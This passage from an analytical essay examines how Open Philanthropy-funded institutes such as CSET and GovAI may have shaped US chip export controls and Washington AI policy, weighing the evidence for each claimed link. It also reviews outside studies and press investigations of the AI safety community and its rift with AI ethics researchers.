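The US government was interested in these controls before CSET existed. In February 2015, four years before the centre opened, the Commerce Department restricted exports to four Chinese organisations because it believed they used supercomputers for nuclear explosives work. It added five more in June 2019. Congress passed a new export control law in 2018, and Commerce then asked for public comments on controlling AI and other emerging technologies. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing on that law in July 2019, before CSET had published most of its work on chips (*Export Control Reform Implementation*, 2020).

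The government had also tried out one of the main legal tools in 2020, when it required licences for chips that foreign factories made for the Chinese company Huawei with American equipment or software. Khan cited this as proof that the approach worked, since Taiwan's largest chipmaker complied. Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, compared the October rule to the action against Huawei but reported that the October rule was far wider. The Dutch government had also decided not to renew a licence to send China the most advanced lithography machines. It did so before Khan and Flynn published their paper, and they praised the decision in it.

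Other think tanks had the same idea. CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security* identified chipmaking equipment as possibly the best target for controls, and quoted the Secretary of Defense on the need to lead in military AI. CNAS's *Countering China's Technonationalism* (2020), on China's dependence on foreign chip technology, came out in the same month as Khan and Flynn's paper. The two papers are not completely independent evidence, because Open Philanthropy gave both think tanks AI governance grants in 2020, though not necessarily for work on chips.

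Chinese military exercises in 2022 also added urgency to preparations that were already "well under way", an official told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025). The US government privately informed Nvidia of new licence requirements for two of its leading AI chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* dates the first public disclosure of these restrictions to 1 September, five weeks before the full rule.

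| Link | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CSET proposed strict equipment controls before the government imposed them | Documented | Papers from 2020 and 2021 |
| CSET's former director helped plan the policy | Documented | Estevez's recollection |
| CSET's research shaped the equipment controls | Plausible | Similar content, and former staff in office |
| CSET's papers led to the ban on most civilian sales | Unsupported | The papers recommended permitting them |
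| There would have been no new controls without CSET | Unsupported | Earlier controls and wide official interest |

CSET therefore probably affected the design or timing of a policy that would have existed in some form anyway. It may have saved officials months of work by giving them a detailed map of the supply chain. A draft of the rule with notes on its sources, or an email with one of Khan's papers attached, would settle much of the question. The public record contains neither, although CSET lists testimony Khan gave to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

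### GovAI's more sceptical advice

Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019), in *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, wrote that export controls are "a poor tool" for technologies such as AI "if not wielded carefully". They gave three reasons. A control works only if the countries that impose it dominate the market, and America had few monopolies in AI. The product should also be easy to track, but software fits on a thumb drive. Finally, controls can damage the industry they are meant to protect.

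Their example of such damage was the satellite industry. They said a 1999 law that put communications satellites under weapons rules contributed to a fall in America's market share from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. But the law can explain only the last part of that decline, which started four years earlier.

Leung and colleagues made an exception for the equipment and expertise behind AI chips, which a few democracies controlled, and here they agreed with CSET. They thanked Flynn for his comments, and Flynn thanked Leung in his own paper six months later, so the two groups knew each other's arguments. But they differed on what governments should do next, so a donor who funded both institutes was supporting more than one policy on China. The GovAI group wanted Washington to concentrate on education, easier visas and cooperation with allies, and possibly to work with China on AI safety research.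 They warned that a military race over technology could be "terribly destructive".

### The National Security Commission on AI

Matheny sat on the 15-member National Security Commission on AI while running CSET. The law firm MassPoint PLLC suggested that the commission's interim report of November 2019 might indicate how the government would control AI exports, and described chips as a choke point.

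In its final report in March 2021, the commission recommended that America stay at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips, and work with the Netherlands and Japan to refuse licences for advanced lithography machines. Khan had made nearly the same proposal about the machines two months earlier. The commission also recommended that humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that America seek the same commitment from Russia and China. That recommendation fits Open Philanthropy's fear of accidents and unintended wars.

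Matheny's seat on the commission is documented, and CSET said the commission had cited the center's research. It is only plausible that he influenced the recommendations himself, since he was one of 15 commissioners and the commission had its own staff. The government later went further than the commission. In September 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that America needed "as large of a lead as possible".

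### The windfall clause

The windfall clause was GovAI's own invention. An AI company promises in advance to give away a substantial part of its profits if they ever become enormous by the standards of the whole economy. Suppose, with invented figures, that the world economy produces $100 trillion a year, and a company agrees to donate 10% of any annual profit above 1% of that amount, or $1 trillion. With a profit of $400 billion it would owe nothing. With a profit of $3 trillion it would owe:

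0.1 × ($3 trillion − $1 trillion) = $200 billion

The promise costs little when the company makes it, because such profits are very unlikely. If the chance of earning $3 trillion in a given year is one in a thousand, and the company would otherwise stay below the threshold, the expected cost for that year is:

0.001 × $200 billion = $200 million

Shareholders might accept this in return for public goodwill. But a company that earned $3 trillion would have a strong reason to escape the promise and could afford excellent lawyers to help it do so. GovAI had some interest in this problem, since Cullen O'Keefe, the proposal's lead author, also wrote a report on legal tools for keeping agreements effective through the upheaval advanced AI might bring.

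GovAI said the project "inspired" the Shared Prosperity Initiative of the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and other organisations. The link is plausible because the two cover similar subjects and the Partnership launched its initiative soon after GovAI developed the proposal. But GovAI was describing its own success, and starting an initiative is much easier than committing to give away future profits. GovAI did not report that any company had adopted the clause.

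### The NeurIPS guide

GovAI's staff wrote pieces with Jan Leike, including a guide to the impact statements that NeurIPS began to require in 2020. The Oxford computer scientist Yarin Gal also co-wrote the guide.

The guide was written in response to the requirement, so it can't have caused it. GovAI counted over 14,000 views, compared with about 12,000 abstracts submitted to the conference. That doesn't mean every team read it, since one person can view a page several times and many readers may not have submitted anything. Testing whether the guide improved the statements would require comparing statements by authors who used it with statements by similar authors who didn't. The guide was widely read, and it is plausible that it improved the statements, but the number of views is no evidence that it led to fewer harmful research projects.

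### Results against the founders' aims

Open Philanthropy had wanted policymakers to pay more attention to accidents and the dangers of a race, and less to superiority for its own sake. By that standard, the chip controls are an awkward success. Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead is close to the attitude Danzig had criticised in *Technology Roulette*. At least one of the people who planned the controls had run the centre that Open Philanthropy created to encourage a different attitude.

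The controls might still reduce risk. A leading developer with more time before its rivals catch up can test its systems for longer, and Dafoe had thought a narrow lead especially dangerous. But the extra time helps only if companies use it for safety, and they may instead race each other within America. China may also respond by building its own supply chain, which would end the exporters' leverage. CSIS's *Managing Semiconductor Exports to China* warned that overly broad restrictions would harm America more than China. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) thought the government had got the scope and timing right despite some flaws, though Wolf was not an outsider, since he had ties to CSET. The argument continued in April 2026. As a committee of the House of Representatives advanced several new export control bills, an expert comment on Wired-Gov maintained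 that controls on chips and hardware alone would not stop China from developing advanced AI.

The other aim was to avoid premature regulation, which the donor feared CSET might encourage. CSET argued for restraint on software. Flynn opposed new controls on general-purpose AI programs, which he compared to a machine shop that can make many specialised tools, and said existing rules already covered the military ones. The Commerce Department had asked about controlling such technologies in November 2018, and by the time of MassPoint's note it had still not introduced corresponding controls. CSET can't take credit for that delay, which began more than a year before Flynn's paper appeared. Influence is also harder to trace when no rule is written, because there is no final text to compare with the advice.

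### Did the security framing feed the rivalry?

Critics say the controls have made relations with China more dangerous. An essay in Phenomenal World argued that the controls strain American chip companies and Taiwan's main chipmaker and escalate tensions over Taiwan. A further charge is that the institutes, by writing about AI as a matter of national security and about chips as a way to keep China dependent, may have made rivalry seem the natural way to think about the technology. Khan and Flynn wrote of "effectively ending China's hope of competing in advanced chip production". A Chinese official who read that would probably not think the paper was about preventing accidents. Leung and colleagues had themselves warned Washington not to stoke hostility with export controls.

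CSET's defenders can reply that the rivalry predated it. The 2015 restrictions and the campaign against Huawei did not depend on CSET, and officials who thought in terms of competition would have found other advisers. Khan presented targeted controls as a way to prevent arms races and protect human rights, and wanted ordinary trade to continue. CSET also argued against excluding Chinese students, which is hard to explain if its purpose was to stir up conflict. And if CSET had not written in the language of security, the officials whom Open Philanthropy hoped to make more cautious might never have read its work.

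This reply convincingly answers the claim that the institutes started the rivalry. It is less convincing against the claim that they intensified it, because detailed plans can make an aggressive policy easier to carry out even when their authors recommend something milder. How much CSET intensified the rivalry depends on how much it influenced the rule, which is uncertain. If CSET deserves credit for the controls, it also shares responsibility for their harm, but it deserves little blame if the government would have acted anyway.

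## Outside studies and press investigations: how others describe the institutes

Outside writers have rarely asked whether GovAI and CSET drew money and people away from technical research, so readers can learn little from them about movement between technical and policy research. Most treat alignment researchers and policy researchers as one community, and ask whether it has taken attention and influence from people who study the harms AI already does. They raise the possibility that the institutes grew at the expense of research on bias, privacy and civil rights.

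### A study of the AI safety community

In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) examined how people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and human extinction had come to form a single "epistemic community", a group with clearly defined shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge. Epidemiologists, for example, broadly agree that preventing disease matters and that certain kinds of study can show how to do it.

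Ahmed and her colleagues examined four parts of the community's life: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers on AI safety, and prize competitions. They began with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums. She acquires new beliefs along with new colleagues, and the researchers argued that the community's social life and its research sustain each other in this way.

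*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography and highlights its warnings about a possible intellectual monoculture, a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and the large influence of a small group on policy. Forecasting illustrates the danger of a monoculture. If ten forecasters have read the same books and one another's estimates, their agreement is worth much less than agreement among ten who formed their opinions independently.

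None of the four subjects is a policy institute. The career advice is the most relevant to GovAI and CSET, since both advertised through 80,000 Hours, and the prize competitions are hardly relevant. Ahmed also said on episode 101 of the philosophy podcast *Overthink* that most people who joined the community had studied computing, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. That description fits alignment researchers much better than GovAI's political scientists or CSET's former intelligence staff.

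The study claims that members have spread through the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, and that this ensures they keep a say in global debates about AI. The founders' careers and the overlapping posts at institutes and AI companies support the claim that they have spread this widely. The rest of CSET's staff fit it less well, since hardly any of them listed AI safety as a research subject.

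Whether CSET belongs to the community depends on the definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes Ahmed and her colleagues as saying that AI safety practitioners generally want to prevent "catastrophic long-term events" caused by machine learning. CSET's papers on student visas would not fit that description. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes the community more broadly as researchers in alignment, governance and related fields with shared commitments, shared methods and overlapping funding sources. CSET clearly drew on the same funding, but most of its staff probably did not hold those commitments.

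The study also covers a later period. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she and her colleagues began it in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, had started giving large sums to a group she had known as tight-knit but marginal. His FTX Future Fund did not exist when GovAI and CSET opened, and it collapsed with his company later in 2022.

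Ahmed had worked in AI policy herself, holding positions at the AI Now Institute and at two Stanford centres, HAI and CISAC. CISAC received policy grant money from Open Philanthropy in 2020. These ties don't discredit her findings, and few people know this field well without having worked in it.

Hendrik Schopmans, an international relations scholar whose work Ahmed and her colleagues cited for their definition, has studied several epistemic communities at once. In *The global governance of … what exactly?*, Schopmans (2026) argues that the experts who advised governments also helped define the problem. Computer scientists, civil society groups and others competed over what AI is, what problems it causes and how to govern it, and the resulting policies partly reflect who won.

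Dafoe's definition of AI governance made experts on war and nuclear weapons relevant, while AI Now's made civil rights lawyers relevant. Both described real problems, but a government with time for only one briefing would have heard something quite different depending on whom it invited.

### What Politico documented

Brendan Bordelon made the most influential accusation against this network in his Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023). He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Zwetsloot's Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows, and Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group in 2022.

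The three senators leading the work on AI legislation for Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow who worked on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for companies that build advanced AI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay fellows' salaries, so a senator can get an expert adviser at no cost to the office.

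Bordelon also described Open Philanthropy's grants to think tanks and the personal ties between the donor and AI companies. Muehlhauser sat on the board of Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to its president. Many of these connections are more recent than the institutes:

| Connection | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Sam Altman leads a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company | 2016 |
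| Open Philanthropy makes its grant to OpenAI | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy pays for the launch of CSET | 2019 |
| Open Philanthropy funds Paul Scharre's work at CNAS | 2020 |
| Moskovitz invests in Anthropic | 2021 |
| Open Philanthropy pays for the first Horizon fellows | 2022 |
| Open Philanthropy gives RAND, now under Matheny, $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity | 2023 |
| Matheny joins a trust that oversees Anthropic | 2023 |

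Only the grants to CSET and CNAS fall between 2018 and 2020. Bordelon did not mention GovAI.

His best evidence of an attempt to shape a law is an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, sent on 19 April 2023. Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the plan kept private because it was unfinished. Blumenthal's legislative framework, written with the Republican senator Josh Hawley, later included licensing.

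By the standard applied earlier to the chip controls, the email is documented and its effect on the framework is plausible. Altman had also urged Congress to require licences, so the senators could have got the idea without RAND. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his Horizon fellow was helping with the plan, and said the senator made his own decisions. Bordelon showed that people funded by the donor were working in the relevant offices at the time. To show that they changed anything, he would have had to compare bills from those offices with bills from similar offices that had no fellow, or find drafts that a fellow had altered.

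Other journalists repeated the story in stronger terms. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune that the organisation was "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Some of the influence was private, as Alstott's email shows, but Bordelon had taken many details about the fellows from Horizon's own website, which publicly listed their names and backgrounds.

### The replies

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that Horizon's staff had begun as consultants to Open Philanthropy, but that it "did not play an active role" in choosing, training or placing the fellows. He also said that many of the policy groups it funded did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. CSET's spokeswoman said Open Philanthropy was still CSET's largest donor but had no control over its research or recommendations, and that some CSET researchers emphasised harms from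 existing AI. RAND said its rules prevented any funder from influencing its results, and CNAS said it took no institutional positions.

These replies answer the accusation that the donor dictates conclusions, for which Bordelon had no evidence. They do not fully answer the concern that a funder can affect which risks policymakers hear more about by choosing whom to fund, even if it never tells researchers what to write. Open Philanthropy made CSET's founding grant partly in this way, choosing Matheny because he already took accidents seriously.

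The one document Bordelon found about selection was an Open Philanthropy page from August 2022, which said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the donor's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Spokespeople for Horizon and the donor said that neither screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. The page doesn't directly contradict them, but applicants who read it would have known which interests to mention.

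Former congressman David Skaggs, who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, went further and said fellows should not work on subjects in which their funder has a policy interest. Applied consistently, that rule would restrict other fellowships too. Zwetsloot and Levine pointed out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for technology fellows. Zwetsloot said he would prefer Congress to employ its own experts, but he did not say how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy.

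The most serious accusation was that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from smaller rivals. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said that only some companies could comply. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful systems would mainly burden the richest companies and leave start-ups alone. Bordelon reported that many experts disagreed with him. Moskovitz promised that any profit from his stake in Anthropic would go to philanthropy. That removes a personal motive, but a donor could still judge a company too kindly.

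Bordelon's headline about a takeover of Washington soon looked exaggerated. The companies did not act as a single campaign. Altman favoured licensing, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". A later Politico report, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a loosely coordinated effort by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others against strict rules. Congressman Ted Lieu, who had said a year earlier that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop.

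By 2025 the other side had much more political money. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* reports on political funds of $100 million and a network, Leading the Future, whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It would be odd for Brockman to help pay for a campaign against AI laws if OpenAI's leaders thought the rules longtermists favoured would protect their business.

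### The charge of distraction

The dispute between AI ethics researchers, who mostly study present harms, and AI safety researchers, who more often study future catastrophe, predates Bordelon's investigation. Piper (2022) described it in *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, several months before the public turn of 2023. She gave biased credit decisions as an example of the problems that concern ethics researchers, and loss of human oversight as the problem that concerns safety researchers.

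Many ethics researchers believe that longtermist money has made their work harder. Attention and funding are limited, they argue, so politicians who worry about extinction have less time for present harms, such as wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition. They consider this loss both large and unfair, because present harms fall mostly on people who already have little power. Jecker (2024) made a version of this argument in a medical ethics journal. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) said more bluntly that privacy and misinformation seem trivial next to annihilation.

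The argument holds only if attention to one subject reduces attention to the other. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about AI in one year, 60 of them about bias. The next year extinction becomes a popular subject and they print 300 stories, 120 of them about bias. Bias has fallen from 60% of the coverage to 40%, but the number of stories about it has doubled. Critics who cite only the share would wrongly conclude that bias had lost attention.

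Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress pays attention to a technology issue for so short a time that "we get one shot". If he is right, a bill on licensing could displace a bill on discrimination even while public interest in both is growing. RAND's spokesman thought analysts could and should discuss both. That is true of analysts, but it doesn't settle how many bills Congress will consider.

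Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing Ahmed's study, made a similar point about staff. He told Hendrix that effective altruist and longtermist nonprofits spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships, and asked how much "oxygen" this took up. He did not explain the figure. It is more than three times what Open Philanthropy set aside for the first Horizon fellows, though the programme may have grown. Civil rights groups also had some access to Congress. In September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and others held a briefing on Capitol Hill that Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought their alliance was badly outmatched in money and organisation.

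The evidence of distraction in 2018–2020 is weak. AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Stanford HAI all grew in those years with money from other donors. If Open Philanthropy had not funded CSET, it would probably have funded another project on catastrophic risk instead. Most of the work GovAI and CSET published was also not about extinction.

The institutes more plausibly caused a loss by hiring people, some of whom AI Now or Stanford might otherwise have hired, and by changing how officials see AI policy. An official who first learned about AI policy from CSET's reports on China may have come to think of it as a branch of national security. Grant records would not show either effect.

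Some critics object to the ideas themselves. *Whose Safety?* draws on Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who group longtermism and effective altruism with transhumanism and several other ideologies under the name TESCREAL and trace their roots to the eugenics movement. Torres, who has some inside knowledge from ten years in the TESCREAL movement, told Hendrix that the leading AI companies, including DeepMind and OpenAI, also emerged from it.

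Tracing an idea's origins can help explain why wealthy donors noticed one danger before another, but it can't show that the danger is imaginary. It is also a poor guide to what an institute's staff believe, since a former CIA analyst who translated Chinese policy papers for CSET did not need any view on transhumanism to do that work.

Not all critics dismiss long-term risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take such risks seriously but object to the attention given to extreme predictions, including optimistic ones from technology executives. Safety researchers less often ask ethics researchers to keep quiet, though Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he considers an AI takeover a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

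*The Stories We Govern By* (2025) adds a third camp, the accelerationists, who consider regulation premature and a threat to innovation. Both ethics and safety researchers could lose to them. For example, researchers worried about bias and researchers worried about loss of control might both support a rule requiring independent tests of AI systems, but the rule could still fail if a company persuaded Congress that such tests would help China.

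### How far apart the two sides are

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics research by looking at who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety or ethics. By their count, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 mixed.

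Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same group. For comparison, their data include 1,233 such authors who wrote only on safety and 1,003 who wrote only on ethics. If these 2,236 specialists had chosen partners at random, about half of their collaborations would have been within a group:

(1,233 ÷ 2,236)² + (1,003 ÷ 2,236)² ≈ 0.51

The division is probably real, but the method exaggerates it. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers. Co-authors share a paper's keywords, so they tend to receive the same label even if neither avoids the other side. The calculation above also leaves out the 2,328 authors with a mixed record, or 51% of those with at least two papers.

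Roytburg and Miller also stressed how few people connect safety and ethics. They found that the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between the two. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of that concentration therefore arises because a few people write with a great many others, as is generally true in research.

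The nearly equal numbers of papers are only weak evidence against the charge of distraction. Roytburg and Miller describe the charge without judging it, and the balance they found partly reflects the choice of conferences, two of which specialise in ethics. Ethics research might also have grown faster without the competition.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares 1,770 AI ethics papers from two conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers from an earlier collection and a list of organisations and individuals. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" were typical of the ethics papers, while the safety papers more often discussed catastrophic risks and technical faults. Researchers in both fields worried about systems nobody can explain, unreliable tests and inadequate regulation, though ethics researchers mostly wanted regulation to establish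 who is liable and safety researchers wanted it to make systems reliable.

Over time the safety papers have become more similar to the ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that the fields may be converging, or that AI writing tools may be making all papers sound alike. They worked from titles and abstracts, and only one of them categorized the papers.

Their list of safety organisations includes GovAI, FHI, RAND and technical groups such as MIRI, but not CSET. Their ethics set consists of everything presented at the two conferences, so a paper on extreme risks given there would count as ethics. These categories suit their purpose, but they would not show a policy researcher's move from GovAI to MIRI as a change of field.

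*A genealogy of AI safety*, a study posted on the forum LessWrong, separates governance from technical subjects. It reports that governance received more money than its publications would predict, while interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, attracted far more scientific attention than its grants would predict. One would expect the governance result if donors were paying for expertise and contacts as well as papers, as Dafoe recommended, but it could also mean that they overpaid. CSET's founding grant was so large that it alone might account for much of the difference.

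Researchers had proposed ways to reconcile the two sides before these studies. *We are fighting a shared battle*, an essay on the EA Forum, lists proposals by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone; Seth Baum; Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas; and Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at the Cambridge centres with links to FHI, so at least some people close to the longtermist institutes wanted to cooperate with ethics researchers.

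### Evidence from different years

Ahmed and her colleagues observed a community through its forums, forecasts and competitions. These sources can show what members read, whom they trust and how newcomers learn the accepted views, but not why Open Philanthropy's staff approved a grant in January 2019. Bordelon could obtain a private email and press spokespeople to explain it. But he was looking for influence, so he had little reason to report on a Senate office where a fellow changed nothing.

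Interviews are better evidence of motives, as long as they date from around the time of the decisions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews about how AI might cause a catastrophe and what mistakes the safety community has made. They took place between March 2023 and February 2024, and the interviewer warns that the answers represent people's views at that time. Someone asked in 2023 about a decision made in 2019 already knows that AI became a major political issue, and may remember having more foresight than she did. Toner's interview of July 2019 doesn't have this problem, although she was advertising jobs in it.

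The community also changed a great deal between the institutes' founding and the arrival of most outside observers. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) calls AI safety a "nascent research community" and notes that it had no independent conference. Ahmed told Overthink that the community wasn't very big when she began her research in 2022. *A genealogy of AI safety* estimates that government funding overtook philanthropy only around 2023.

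Open Philanthropy could hardly have planned the Washington network of 2023 when it founded CSET. It had seen Matheny's departure as a risk rather than a step towards RAND, and the first Horizon fellowships were still three years away.
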